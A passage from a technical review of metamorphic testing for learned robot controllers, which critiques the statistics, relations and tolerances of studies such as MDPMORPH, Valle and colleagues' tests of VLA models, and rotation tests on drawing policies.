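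or more from every best path. In a narrow corridor where the best paths differ by at most 0.2 metres, a difference of 0.5 metres puts one robot at least 0.15 metres from any best path. In the obstacle example, passing on the left and on the right are both best, so D is at least 2 metres and a difference of 2 metres proves nothing.

### An example with 200 tasks

Suppose a tester runs a controller once on each of 200 tasks and once on the rotated version of each.

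| | Follow-up succeeds | Follow-up fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Source succeeds** | 150 | 30 |
| **Source fails** | 10 | 10 |

The controller succeeds in 180 source runs (90%) and 160 follow-up runs (80%). The 160 pairs with equal outcomes contribute nothing to this difference, which comes entirely from the 40 pairs that disagree. If the rotation made no difference on average, each of the 40 would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from an even one:

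(30 − 10)²/(30 + 10) = 10.

A value this large would occur by chance about once in 600 tests. When few pairs disagree, it is better to calculate the probability exactly. *When One Step Is Enough* (2026), which compares versions of robot controllers, does so when there are fewer than 25 such pairs. Here the exact calculation is

p = 2 × [C(40, 0) + C(40, 1) + … + C(40, 10)]/2⁴⁰ ≈ 0.0022,

where C(40, j) is the number of ways to choose j pairs from 40. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference in success rates runs from 4 to 16 percentage points.

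If the symmetry is valid and the tasks are a fair, independent sample, this is strong evidence that the controller does worse on the rotated tasks. The inequality for shortfalls also implies that at least some failures on the rotated tasks were avoidable, an estimated ten per hundred tasks. The result doesn't show why the failures occurred, or how the controller would do after a different rotation or on a real robot. The ten tasks that failed in both versions may be impossible, or the controller may have a fault that the comparison can't detect.

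If the simulator and the controller are deterministic, all 40 disagreements are avoidable failures, including the ten in the source runs, and the tester needs no statistics to establish this. If either involves chance, the ten reversals suggest that some of the other 30 are ordinary variation too, and only further runs can identify the tasks where the rotation affects the outcome.

McNemar's test detects a difference only if more tasks fail in one version than in the other. If 20 tasks had failed only in the source and 20 only in the follow-up, the statistic would be 0. In a deterministic simulator, the controller would still have 40 avoidable failures. With a random controller, the tester can compare the 40 disagreements with the number of disagreements between repeated source runs. If the repeated runs disagree on only five tasks, the rotation has changed which tasks the controller can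 do, even though its success rate is the same.

The test also assumes that the pairs are independent. Counting each of the 200 pairs four times would raise the statistic from 10 to 40 without adding any information, and repeated runs from the same starting state cause a milder form of this problem. Sheng and colleagues ran each seed three times, so they used a bootstrap that keeps the repeats together. They drew whole seeds at random, with replacement, thousands of times, and measured how much the difference varied.

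A small difference does not prove that the controller treats both versions equally. Suppose a tester runs 20 pairs, and one pair fails only in the source and another only in the follow-up. The difference in failure rate is 0, but its 90% confidence interval extends roughly 12 percentage points either way. Sheng and colleagues call two conditions equivalent only if the whole 90% interval lies within five points of zero, a margin they fixed in advance.

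### Many runs of one task

The 200 tasks give an average over starting states. To find out whether one state is a problem, the tester has to run the controller many times from both that state and its transformed version, then compare the two sets of results. Guderlei and Mayer introduced this approach as statistical metamorphic testing. It uses a statistical test to check whether two sets of outputs could have come from the same distribution, instead of checking whether two outputs are equal.

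Smaller differences take more runs to detect. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 0.6 and 0.7, at the 5% significance level, requires about 356 independent runs of each controller. The same kind of calculation gives a little over 30 runs in each scene for the arm whose success rates are 0.96 in one scene and 0.71 in the other.

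*Testing convolutional neural network based deep learning systems* applies statistical metamorphic testing to image-processing networks whose training starts from random weights, so that testers don't have to fix the seed. Many runs of one trained controller show whether that controller has a problem, but testers have to train and test several controllers to learn whether the training method tends to produce it.

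### Testing many transformations

A tester who tries 20 valid rotations, each at the 5% level, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent (1 − 0.95²⁰). The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, here 0.05/20 = 0.0025. The result from the 200 tasks, with p = 0.0022, would still be significant, but not with 25 rotations, where the limit is 0.002. *CauSyncVLA* (2026) applies the correction to four tests of a robot controller. A comparison with 80 disagreements one way and 14 the other easily remains significant, while a split of 24 to 17 was inconclusive even before the correction.

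If all 20 rotations are compared with the same source runs, and those runs happened to go unusually well, every rotation looks harmful. Repeating the source runs reduces this risk.

The tester can search for the state s and transformation g with the largest loss, V^π(s) − V^π(gs), instead of trying transformations in a fixed order. *Adaptive Metamorphic Testing with Contextual Bandits* (Spieker and Gotlieb, 2019) develops such a search for image-recognition programs. Its search program uses features of an image to choose one of seven transformations, such as a blur or a rotation, and receives a reward if the recognition program's output breaks the relation. Over time it learns which transformations break the relation for which images, but it keeps trying others at random.

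Spieker and Gotlieb also looked for the smallest rotation that causes a failure. Their program earned 10,000 points for finding a failure at 5 degrees, and the points halved with each further 5 degrees. A failure at a small rotation is often easier to investigate because the two scenes look almost the same, though for a robot with an exact symmetry, it is no more of a fault than a failure at 90 degrees.

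When outcomes are random, a search for the worst states tends to find ones where the controller was just unlucky. Suppose a controller succeeds 90% of the time in every state, and the tester compares ten source runs with ten follow-up runs in each of 100 states. The worst state will usually show a loss of 30 or 40 percentage points by chance alone. The tester therefore has to run the worst cases again with new random numbers, and can't use the search results to estimate how often the controller fails. Similarly, in Sheng and colleagues' study of a recovery program, an improvement of 6.9 points on the development runs fell to 3.9 when they repeated the test on new seeds.

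Once a violation is confirmed, shortening the test makes the failure easier to understand. Delta debugging, which Valle, Ali and Arrieta use, removes parts of a failing test and keeps each reduction that still produces the failure. Their version repeats the runs and compares the failures statistically. The shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, because they left out events that added random variation. In metamorphic testing, the tester must shorten the source test and its transformed version in the same way.

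### What Gimitest automates

Most simulators for learned controllers have a "reset" function, which starts a new run, and a "step" function, which carries out one action. Gimitest, the tool by Gross and colleagues, wraps both so that a tester can insert code before and after each call without rewriting the simulator. Code that runs after a reset can put the robot into a chosen starting state, which many simulators don't otherwise allow. Code around each step can change the observation, apply a disturbance or check the result. A logger stores the states, actions and rewards.

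These functions handle much of the setup, running and recording of the two versions. The tester still has to supply the transformation, the relation and the tolerance, and make sure the first observation matches the new starting state. Gimitest also doesn't guarantee that a relation is a symmetry. In their own example, Gross and colleagues double the gravity and expect a spacecraft to use more thrust, but doubling the gravity changes the task and its best return.

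In one demonstration, they used Eniser and colleagues' method of easier and harder states to test a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart. They made the task easier by bringing the pole closer to vertical, and found more than 100 cases in which the controller succeeded from the harder start but failed from the easier one. In another, they searched for forces that would make a lunar lander crash. An evolutionary search and a fuzzing method, which modifies promising inputs, each found particular clusters of failures. Random testing showed that the lander was especially vulnerable to a push down and to the right, so guided search cannot fully replace random sampling.

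Gimitest can't yet run tests in parallel, which slows comparisons that need hundreds of runs each. Gross and colleagues also haven't studied it with external simulators such as CARLA, which is used for autonomous driving.

### On a physical robot

On hardware, the tester can't set the state exactly or replay a gust of wind, and someone has to put the apple back by hand. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) describes matching the starting scene by laying a stored picture over the live camera image, and *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) uses the same technique. For a metamorphic test, the stored picture must show the correctly rotated scene. The tester should also put the apple back in its original place several times, so that the baseline includes placement errors.

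On real robots, the tester can still match the controller's random numbers across runs because a computer generates them, and *When One Step Is Enough* does this. Changes in lighting, battery charge and wear are harder to control, so *Mulligan* uses only pairs that ran within one session. Alternating the order of the source and follow-up runs also helps, since otherwise one version might always run with warmer motors.

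The person judging the runs can also bias the results. Both *Mulligan* and *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* keep evaluators from knowing which controller they are watching. A rotated scene is harder to disguise, but the tester can rotate the videos back to a common orientation and have a second person score them.

The main limit is the number of runs. According to *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), evaluations of robot manipulation often have only 10 to 60 trials. McNemar's exact test can reach the 5% level only if at least six pairs disagree, and if exactly six do, all must disagree in the same direction (p = 2/2⁶ = 0.03). *Physical AI* calculates that even 20 successes in 20 trials show only that the success rate is probably above 83%. The survey also describes a sequential test that allows testers to check the data repeatedly and stop early, which can require up to 32% fewer trials.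 Checking an ordinary McNemar test after every pair and stopping as soon as it is significant will produce far too many false alarms.

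## What have metamorphic tests found in learned controllers?

Most experiments with metamorphic tests of learned controllers have taken place in simulators, where it is easy to do hundreds of runs. Most have used relations other than symmetries, comparing a task with an easier one, a starting state with a slightly different one, or an instruction with a reworded one. The main exception is *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, which generalises Pac-Man rules by rotating them in quarter turns. In six Pac-Man levels, 8 to 16% of the resulting rule sets raised the score significantly, compared with at most 4% of randomly generated rule sets. The other studies don't rotate a whole task, but their results show design problems that rotation tests can also have.

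### Failing the easier task

Eniser and colleagues reported some of the earliest results in 2022. They trained one neural network for each of three simulated tasks, and for each task they defined a change that makes it easier:

- **Highway.** A car drives to the end of a two-lane road, with fast traffic on the left and slow traffic on the right. Removing a car ahead makes the task easier.
- **LunarLander.** A spacecraft has to touch down on its legs on uneven ground. Lowering the ground gives it more time to land.
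- **BipedalWalker.** A two-legged robot walks across rough ground. Smoothing the ground makes falls easier to avoid.

The opposite change makes each task harder. All three controllers performed well in ordinary runs. The lander, for example, averaged 175 points out of a possible 200.

Eniser and colleagues used a program to collect test states. It started a run, took some random actions and kept the resulting state if it was far enough from those already collected. For each state, the oracle tried up to 500 harder versions, each with a single change, such as one extra car. It reported a fault if the controller did better in a harder version than in the original. The team ran every experiment eight times, for 24 hours each time.

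Highway is simple enough to calculate the lowest failure probability any controller could achieve, which allows a comparison between the metamorphic oracle and a perfect one. On average, the perfect oracle found 588.7 states where the controller failed more often than necessary (a fault in expectation), and the metamorphic oracle found 553.2, or 94% as many. For seed-specific faults, where some other controller would have succeeded under the same random seed, the perfect oracle found 79.8 and the metamorphic oracle found 71.2. The action-level rule, which requires the same first action in both versions, correctly identified only 40.3.

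The seed-specific counts are much lower because that oracle tests each state with only one seed. If the controller doesn't crash under that seed, the oracle reports no fault, even if the controller would crash under many others.

A simpler oracle reports every failure as a fault. In LunarLander, Eniser and colleagues searched for a way to land safely from the states where the controller had failed, and concluded that at least half of the failures were unavoidable. At least half of the simpler oracle's reports would therefore have been wrong. This figure applies to the test states, some of which followed up to 25 random actions that may already have made a crash unavoidable. The proportion could be quite different in ordinary operation.

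The number of faults also depends on how the tester collects the states. The method found an average of 59.1 seed-specific faults in a LunarLander controller when it kept states a minimum distance apart, and 336.2 in the same controller when it didn't, many of them presumably near-duplicates. Testers can use such counts to compare how many faults two oracles find in the same states, but not to measure how faulty a controller is.

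The search for faults in expectation can produce false alarms by chance. The researchers estimated each failure probability from 50 runs, and the oracle stopped as soon as one harder version had a lower estimate than the tested state. If a controller fails 10% of the time in the tested state and in all 500 harder versions, at least one of the 500 estimates will almost certainly be lower by luck. In LunarLander, however, the oracle found only slightly more faults in expectation than seed-specific ones, so luck can't have added many there. The search for seed-specific faults avoids this problem because it doesn't estimate probabilities.

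When Gross and colleagues applied the method to a pole balanced on a cart, the faults typically occurred where the pole started at a large or a negative angle. The physics is the same whether the pole leans left or right, so testing each start alongside its mirror image would show directly whether the controller handles one side worse than the other.

### Deriving the relation automatically

In the three tasks above, a person decided which changes make the task easier. Eisenhut and colleagues used a program to determine this for planning problems, such as stacking blocks in a given order. The program splits a problem into small parts, compares the possible states of each part, and adds up the results to get D(s, t), the lower bound on the saving from starting in t instead of s. It does this once per problem, and comparing two states is then quick.

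The researchers used D in two ways. The first changes one variable of the tested state, runs the controller from up to ten altered states, and compares the costs. The second, which needs fewer new runs, stores the lowest known cost for every state seen so far and uses D to work out what that cost implies for the others. The controller has a fault in any state that has a lower-cost plan than the one it found.

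They tested neural networks trained to plan in nine kinds of problem, none of which involved a physical robot or randomness. The table shows the percentage of tested states in which each method found a fault, for four of the nine. "Search" means an ordinary planning program that looks for a better plan than the controller's.

| Problem | Altered states | Shared costs | Search alone | Shared costs and search | All methods together |
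|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 11.0 | 32.9 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| Satellite | 42.7 | 52.7 | 54.5 | 58.1 | 58.4 |
| Storage | 10.8 | 3.8 | 32.6 | 32.6 | 32.6 |
| Transport | 25.0 | 27.5 | 35.3 | 35.4 | 35.6 |

In Gripper, comparing the controller with itself on altered states revealed a fault in 11% of states, though at least 84% had one. This is partly because the networks were too slow to make more than ten comparisons per state in a reasonable time. It is also because the method compares only the controller's own runs, whereas search provides a better solution to measure them against.

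The main advantage of the metamorphic methods was speed. In three of the nine kinds of problem, search took more than half an hour to match a version of the shared-cost method that included a short search. There is often no planner that reliably finds better solutions for a robot arm that handles objects, so the tester may be able to make only the weaker comparison.

### Detecting damaged controllers

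Eniser and colleagues could check their oracle against the truth in only one task. Another way to evaluate a test is to damage a controller on purpose and check whether the test detects the damage. Li and colleagues did this for MDPMORPH, their framework of nine relations, using the lander, the walker and the pole on a cart. The table groups the relations by what they compare and gives the average share of damaged controllers that each relation detected, as a range where a row covers three relations.

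| Follow-up test | Expected result | Pole on cart | Lander | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start changed slightly by noise, a constant or a scale factor (three relations) | Nearly the same first action | 0.74–0.77 | 0.84–0.88 | 0.79–0.94 |
| Same start, fewer steps | Less total reward | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| Start changed slightly, as in the first row (three relations) | Nearly the same states at the end | 0.54–0.63 | 1.00 | 0.90–0.91 |
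| Same start again | Nearly the same sequence of states | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Same start again | Nearly the same sequence of rewards | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The average detection rate across the nine relations was 0.73 for the pole, 0.93 for the lander and 0.87 for the walker. Together, the relations detected every damaged controller.

The researchers made the mutants by altering the trained networks, for example by adding noise to their weights, switching off neurons or removing a layer's effect. They made 160 mutants for each task, used 80 to set the thresholds and kept the other 80 for evaluation. A mutant counted as detected if it violated the relation in at least one of 100 test pairs.

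Most of these mutants were easy to detect because they performed far worse than the original controllers. The originals completed 95%, 96% and 90% of their tasks, while the mutants averaged 7%, 42% and 21%. For both the pole and the walker, at least half of the mutants completed almost none. Counting completed tasks over the same 100 runs and flagging every mutant that did worse than the original would have caught 76, 80 and 75 of the 80 mutants in each task, more than the average relation detected in any of the three tasks. A few of the small differences in completion may have been due to chance, but the comparison shows that the detection rates are little evidence of how well metamorphic tests find subtle faults. A metamorphic test is most useful for a controller that succeeds almost everywhere and fails in a few situations, and few of the mutants were like that.

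The most consistent relation, in the last row of the table, compares the rewards from two runs of the controller that begin in the same state, without transforming the task. In *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with MDPMORPH*, Li, Zheng and colleagues describe a mutant that violated the similar relation for states. The mutant kept the pole balanced in the first run but let it fall in the second. These controllers always choose the same action in the same state, so the difference must have come from the small random disturbances that the researchers had added to the simulator. The relation therefore detects controllers that small disturbances can upset, but it would miss a mutant that dropped the pole in the same way every time.

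The relation about fewer steps depends on total reward increasing with every step. This is true for the pole task, where the controller earns 1 for every step the pole stays up. But a robot that loses 0.1 for every second until it reaches its goal has less reward after three seconds than after one, even if it is driving perfectly.

### What the thresholds and the mutants leave out

MDPMORPH sets its thresholds on the assumption that the original controller is correct. Each violation by that controller raises the threshold and each pass lowers it slightly, until the threshold settles. The final thresholds triggered no alarms for the original controller in any test, even though the original walker failed one task in ten. If the walker walks safely in one run and falls in another from the same start, the threshold has to be high enough to accept the difference. Users can avoid this by choosing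 their own thresholds, but they need to know how much variation the task allows.

The mutants also differ from the faults that developers usually introduce. In *μPRL*, Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) analysed 2,787 items from programming forums and code repositories to catalogue faults in how people train controllers. These include badly designed rewards, too little training, observations on unsuitable scales, and training runs that always start from the same state. A controller trained from a single starting state may work near that state and fail elsewhere. Rotating the task might expose this fault, but randomly damaging a trained network is unlikely to reproduce it.

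Thomas and colleagues used their catalogue to derive 15 ways of inserting realistic faults and implemented eight of them. Li and colleagues left out faults that arise during training because each retraining took about an hour and a half and the results were hard to reproduce. Their detection rates therefore apply to damaged networks and may not carry over to badly trained ones.

### A "translation" that isn't a symmetry

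MDPMORPH's "translation" relation adds a constant vector to the starting state and requires the first action to stay nearly the same. It doesn't move the task to another place.

For the pole on a cart, a true translation moves the cart along the track without changing its speed or the pole's angle and angular speed. If the ends of the track are too far away to matter, the task is the same and the best push doesn't change. MDPMORPH's constant vector can also change the speeds and the angle. If the pole leans a little further, the task is slightly different. The controller should then act similarly only because the two states are close together, so the relation tests whether it responds smoothly to small changes.

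A valid translation can be large, but the smoothness relation covers only small changes, which Li and colleagues limited to 0.02 for controllers with a fixed list of actions. Such a controller can violate the relation without being wrong. If the cart can only be pushed left or right, the correct action switches at some boundary, and two states on opposite sides of it can be arbitrarily close.

Li and colleagues justify their relations by assuming that small changes in a state or an action cause only small changes in the next state and the reward. They checked this for the continuous quantities in each simulator and left out quantities that jump, such as whether a leg touches the ground. A robot that handles objects constantly makes and breaks contact, so the assumption is weakest in the situations where many grasps fail.

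### Robots that follow instructions

In 2026, Valle and colleagues carried out the largest of these studies, testing five VLA models (OpenVLA, π₀, SpatialVLA, GR00T-N1.5 and EO-1) on two simulated robot arms. The first arm picked up objects or moved one object near another, and the second put one object on or inside another.

They began with 1,864 runs that had passed the simulator's success check. From each run they made five follow-up tests, which gave 9,320 pairs. Three of the five changes should leave the robot's path roughly as it was:

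- replacing the verb in the instruction with a synonym, such as "grab" for "pick"
- adding an object 0.1 metres from the target
- changing the brightness of the lighting.

The other two should change the path:

- negating the instruction, as in "Don't pick the apple"
- moving the target object.

The researchers compared the gripper's two paths using the Fréchet distance, which measures how far apart the paths get, regardless of timing. They set tolerances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 metres. For a synonym substitution, for example, a distance of 0.15 metres violated the relation at the 0.1-metre tolerance but satisfied it at the other two. They also applied the ordinary success check to every follow-up run.

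| Setting | Failed the success check only | Violated the relation only | Both | Neither | Pairs that violated the relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (0.1 m) | 640 | 3,527 | 3,655 | 1,498 | 77% |
| Medium (0.2 m) | 1,776 | 1,991 | 2,519 | 3,034 | 48% |
| Loose (0.3 m) | 2,877 | 882 | 1,418 | 4,143 | 25% |

(The paper prints 8882 instead of 882 for the loose setting. Only 882 agrees with its total of 5,177 flagged pairs.)

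EO-1 accounts for 39% of all pairs and OpenVLA for 6%, because EO-1 had 728 successful source runs and OpenVLA had 116.

Adding an object caused the most violations overall. At the loose setting, it had the highest violation rate in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Negating the instruction also caused many violations. Using synonyms and changing the lighting caused fewer, and their results depended more on the tolerance.

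Valle and colleagues conclude that the success check and the metamorphic relations complement each other, and they recommend the medium setting as the best compromise. At that setting, the relations flag many failures that the success check also finds, as well as almost 2,000 pairs that pass the check.

### How much of the result comes from the tolerance?

The researchers chose the three tolerances from distances observed in a preliminary analysis. The strict tolerance is near the 20th percentile, the medium one is at the median and the loose one is near the 80th percentile. By definition, about 80%, 50% and 20% of distances exceed these values, so the observed violation rates of 77%, 48% and 25% largely follow from the choice of percentiles. The match isn't exact, partly because the two relations that require a change in the path work differently. If every model had followed its original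 path twice as closely and the researchers had chosen the tolerances in the same way, the rates would have been about the same.

The choice of tolerance also explains much of the overlap with the success check. The number of follow-up runs that failed the check is 4,295 (46% of the total) at every setting. Flagging 77% of pairs at random would catch about 3,310 of these failures, and the strict setting caught 3,655.

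Still, violations give some information about failure. The table below shows the share of follow-up runs that failed the success check, for pairs that violated the relation and for pairs that did not.

| Setting | Failure rate with a violation | Failure rate without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 51% | 30% |
| Medium | 56% | 37% |
| Loose | 62% | 41% |

At each setting, runs in pairs with a violation failed about 20 percentage points more often than runs in pairs without one. A violation therefore gives a tester only weak evidence that a particular run was faulty.

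Pairs that violated the relation but passed the success check are harder to interpret, because two equally good ways of lifting the apple can easily have paths more than 0.1 metres apart. Valle and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, describing violations as potential faults.

The success check gives a more direct result, since it tests an outcome-level relation and needs no tolerance for paths. A synonym, a distant object or a small change in brightness should not stop a robot from completing a task that it completed before. The total of 4,295 failures also includes pairs with negated instructions, where a robot that obeys leaves the apple on the table and may fail the ordinary check for doing so, and pairs with moved targets, which may be harder to reach. Even if the follow-up run failed in all 1,864 pairs of each of these two kinds, at least 567 failures must have come from the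 other three changes. That is 10% of the 5,592 pairs with those changes, and the true share may be much higher.

Some of these failures might have happened without any change, because keeping only successful source runs creates the bias that Sheng and colleagues' repeated runs revealed. Valle and colleagues selected successful runs because they wanted to see what the relations would find in runs that the success check had passed, and because they thought that starting from failures would inflate the results. They used the same random seed to set up every scene, but some of the models, including π₀ and GR00T-N1.5, generate actions by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, so the same scene can still lead to different movements. Repeating each source run unchanged would have shown how many of the failures, and how much of the distance between paths, were due to ordinary variation.

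### Extra objects and negated instructions

An extra object 0.1 metres from the apple may affect the task. An apple is seven or eight centimetres wide, and an open gripper needs room on both sides. A robot might correctly approach from another direction to avoid the object, which would violate the relation at the strict setting. Adding an object also makes the task harder in the sense that Eniser and colleagues use, so a failure in the follow-up run doesn't prove a fault unless the tester can show that the object wasn't in the way. A success with the extra object and a failure without it would be stronger evidence of a fault.

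The relation for negated instructions has a different weakness, because it only requires the two paths to be far enough apart. A robot that picks up the apple from the left when told to pick it up, and from above when told not to, satisfies the relation but disobeys the second instruction. Checking whether the apple has left the table would better test whether the robot understood "don't".

### Moving only the target

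The relation for moved targets shifts an object and expects the path to shift with it, so it looks the most like a symmetry test. But it leaves the arm's base, the camera and everything else on the table in place. The apple may now be farther from the arm, close to a joint limit or behind another object, so the best achievable return can change, as it can when only the goal moves in the flat-floor scene.

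Valle and colleagues don't require equal success. If the target moves by a distance d, the Fréchet distance F between the two paths must satisfy

αd ≤ F ≤ βd,

where α and β set how strongly the path should respond. The lower limit is meant to catch a robot that ignores the move, and the upper limit a robot that overreacts. The paper gives no values for α and β, so it is unclear how strict the test was.

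The lower limit is sound for picking up an apple. The leash in the definition of the Fréchet distance has to connect the ends of the two paths, so F is at least the distance between those ends. If both runs end with the gripper at the apple, that distance is d. If the robot reaches for the old position both times, F is close to 0, which is strong evidence that it hasn't responded to the move. Lifting the apple in a different direction shifts the ends slightly, so α should be somewhat below 1.

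The same limit can fail when the robot has to carry the apple somewhere. Suppose the gripper starts on the left, with the apple 10 centimetres to its right and the destination at 30 centimetres. The tester moves the apple to the 20-centimetre mark. A good robot follows the same line from left to right in both runs, but stops at a different point to pick up the apple. The paths differ only by a few centimetres of up-and-down movement, even though the apple has moved 10 centimetres.

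The upper limit has no such basis for any of the tasks. A small move can put the apple on the other side of an obstacle, where the best route is completely different. Even without an obstacle, the robot may have several equally good ways to reach the apple and choose a different one after the move. So a violation of the upper limit is only a reason to look at the run.

### What the experts saw

Valle and colleagues had two experts watch videos of 192 flagged pairs to find out what kinds of failure had occurred. Half the pairs came from failures of the success check and half from violations of the relations. For each pair, the experts described in their own words why the robot had failed. The researchers then sorted the descriptions into problems with handling objects, with movement, and with planning and reasoning.

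Failures that only the success check detected were mostly in planning and reasoning, such as stopping before the task was finished or carrying out the steps in the wrong order. Violations of the metamorphic relations revealed more varied problems. Some robots swung back and forth, corrected their movement abruptly or bumped into things. Others detoured around objects unrelated to the task or adapted poorly when the target moved.

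These descriptions show that some violations correspond to real defects, including defects in runs that had passed the success check, but they don't show how many violations do. The experts were asked to explain why the robot had failed, which assumes that it had, so we can't tell from their review what share of the violations were false alarms. They also saw only flagged pairs, so we can't tell how many defects both methods missed.

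The sample also can't be used to estimate how common each type of failure is. The researchers took equal numbers from the two methods and tried to include as many models, relations and tasks as possible, so rare combinations may be overrepresented. A simple random sample of the same size, 192 pairs, would estimate a proportion to within about seven percentage points. Each expert spent about an hour and a half on the whole set, or 28 seconds per pair, which is enough to notice a collision but may not be enough to judge whether a long path was necessary.

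With a modest change to the review, the researchers could have measured the false alarms by mixing flagged and unflagged pairs, hiding which were which, and asking the experts whether either robot had done anything wrong. At the same speed, each expert could have judged 400 pairs in a little over three hours.

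## Have rotations and translations themselves exposed faults?

Rotating a task has exposed failures in a learned controller, but only in a simulation where the researchers expected them because they had trained the controller on a single orientation. A test that rotates and shifts the world has also helped to check repairs to conventional navigation software after a researcher inserted faults into it. Neither study shows a rotation revealing an unknown fault in a learned controller on a physical robot. The tests by Valle and colleagues, which move targets, and those in MDPMORPH, which alter starting states, can't provide that evidence because they change the task.

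### A policy that can draw only upright letters

Hadjiloizou and colleagues trained policies for a simulated robot with two arms that move in a plane. The robot has to trace the letters C and N at the same time, one with each hand. At every step, the policy receives the joint angles and outputs joint velocities. Three other inputs specify the letters' angle, their size, and whether the robot should draw the mirror image.

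The researchers used five demonstrations for training and two for testing. One policy learned only from the five demonstrations. The others also learned from transformed copies: first rotations in steps of 30 degrees, then rotations plus letters at 50 to 100% of full size, and finally both of these plus mirror images, in which the arms exchange roles. The tests used rotations in steps of 15 degrees, so about half of the angles were new to every policy. The table shows the average error, measured from the correctly transformed demonstration.

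| Training data | Original letters | Rotated | Rotated and scaled | Rotated, scaled and mirrored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.20 | 3.84 | 3.01 | 2.80 |
| With rotations | 0.12 | 0.13 | 3.56 | 3.98 |
| With rotations and scaling | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 3.64 |
| With all three | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The policy trained only on the demonstrations could reproduce them, but its error was 19 times larger on the rotated letters. The errors varied widely because some runs went far off course. These failures were avoidable, since the policy trained with rotations drew the same letters on the same robot with an error of 0.13.

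This is good evidence that a rotation can expose a real weakness in a learned controller, but weaker evidence that such tests discover anything new, because the cause was known in advance. The first policy had seen only upright letters, so it couldn't learn what the angle input meant. A tester who didn't know how the policy was trained would have learned more from the result.

This wasn't strictly a metamorphic test, because the researchers had a correct answer for every letter. But the first policy draws upright letters well, so a tester could have rotated the policy's drawing of an upright letter, compared it with the policy's attempt at the rotated letter, and found the same failures without any demonstrations.

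The transformation also differs from rotating the whole scene, because the robot's shoulders stay in place. Hadjiloizou and colleagues calculate the joint movements that carry the hand along the rotated letter. An arm with four joints can do this in many ways, so they choose the smallest movement. They use only transformations that keep the letter within the arms' reach, and they score each run by its distance from the demonstration instead of by a reward. Shrinking a letter also shrinks the errors in drawing it, which may explain some of the low numbers in the two right-hand columns.

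In a further experiment, the researchers trained policies with rotations at intervals between 5 and 90 degrees. With wide intervals, the error grew as the requested angle got further from the nearest training angle, although most letters kept their shape. A policy trained on quarter turns may therefore pass a test that uses only quarter turns, so testers should also try angles in between, such as 45 degrees.

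On a physical humanoid robot, the researchers ran only policies trained with transformed copies of the demonstrations. One policy drew letters under 17 transformations. Another learned to grasp a pan by its handle from two right-arm demonstrations, then did so with either arm at five new orientations. These runs show that a policy can work under rotation on hardware, but not whether a policy trained only on the untransformed demonstrations would have failed there as it did in simulation.

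### Mirroring the paths of pedestrians

A robot that moves among people may use a learned model to predict where they will walk. Such a model doesn't act, so testers have no return to compare, and the same pedestrian could plausibly take many different paths. In *Evaluating Human Trajectory Prediction with Metamorphic Testing*, Spieker, Belmecheri and colleagues (2024) tested the model YNet on paths that drones had filmed on a university campus. YNet receives a pedestrian's recent path and an overhead map of the surroundings, and produces 20 possible continuations.

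The researchers mirrored the path and the map together, along either axis. They used a map that marks types of ground, such as road and pavement, instead of a photograph, because mirroring a photograph would reverse any writing in it. In another test, they changed the factor by which YNet shrinks its input from 0.25 to 0.2 or 0.3. The predictions should then change only in the corresponding way.

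Since YNet's predictions vary randomly, the researchers compared sets of 20 paths using the Wasserstein distance, which pairs each path in one set with a path in the other so that the total distance between paired paths is as small as possible. They first ran the original input eight times to measure how much the sets normally differ. They then ran the transformed input once and applied the same transformation to the eight original sets. They counted a violation whenever the distance between the new set and one of these eight was unusual at the 5% significance level.

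The dataset also contains the path each pedestrian actually took, so the researchers could check whether YNet's prediction error had changed significantly. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which it did.

| Transformation | Seconds predicted | Set of paths | Average error of the 20 paths | Error of the best path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirroring | 4.8 | 61–62 | 65 | 26–27 |
| Rescaling | 4.8 | 71 | 76 | 36 |
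| Mirroring | 30 | 34 | 37–38 | 39–43 |
| Rescaling | 30 | 44 | 48 | 41 |

The violation rate exceeds the roughly 5% expected if mirroring made no difference, so YNet clearly treats many mirrored scenes differently. The exact excess is uncertain because the study had no control that compared each original input with an unchanged copy. Violations were about as frequent as changes in average error, which suggests that the Wasserstein test can detect such changes without using the true path.

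But a change in error may be an improvement, and Spieker and colleagues didn't confirm that individual violations were faults. For the short predictions, the best of the 20 paths usually stayed about as accurate as before. Whether the changes matter depends on how a robot uses the predictions. For example, a planner that avoids all 20 paths could react to changes in the other paths even when the best one stays as accurate.

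Mirroring may also change the task slightly. Where people tend to keep to the right, mirrored pedestrians keep to the left, and a good model might predict paths for them that aren't mirror images of the originals. Rescaling doesn't alter what the pedestrians do, but it removes or adds detail and gives YNet images of a size it didn't train on. The recordings show real people, but no robot acted on the predictions, so the violation rates can't be applied to controllers on physical robots.

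### Navigation software with known faults

A fault is easier to confirm when the researcher has inserted it. *ROBODX* (Dan, 2026) inserts faults into robot software to study how well AI coding models repair it. The robot is a simulated vehicle with two driven wheels that follows a route of waypoints. Its navigation software uses explicit formulas, not a learned model, to estimate the robot's position and steer. The coding models edit this software but don't drive the robot.

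A program called the verifier checks each repair, in part by running each of three test missions twice without sensor noise, once as given and once with the whole world shifted and rotated. It then undoes the shift and rotation on the second path, and the two paths must agree to within two centimetres.

This trajectory-level relation could raise false alarms if the robot had two equally good ways round an obstacle. Here, the robot has little choice of route, and the simulation has no randomness once the noise is removed. The simulation also has no slopes or physical contact, so the robot can move in the same way in the transformed world, where its waypoints have moved too. The verifier accepted the correct repair in all 592 checks, two for each of 296 tasks, so the rotation-and-shift check raised no false alarms on 888 pairs of missions.

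Dan can insert 143 kinds of fault, 45 of which involve converting coordinates. In one, the program shifts a position before rotating it instead of afterwards. Suppose a waypoint is at (1, 0) on the route's map, and the map's origin is at (10, 0) on the floor. As long as the map isn't rotated, both orders put the waypoint at (11, 0), and the robot drives correctly.

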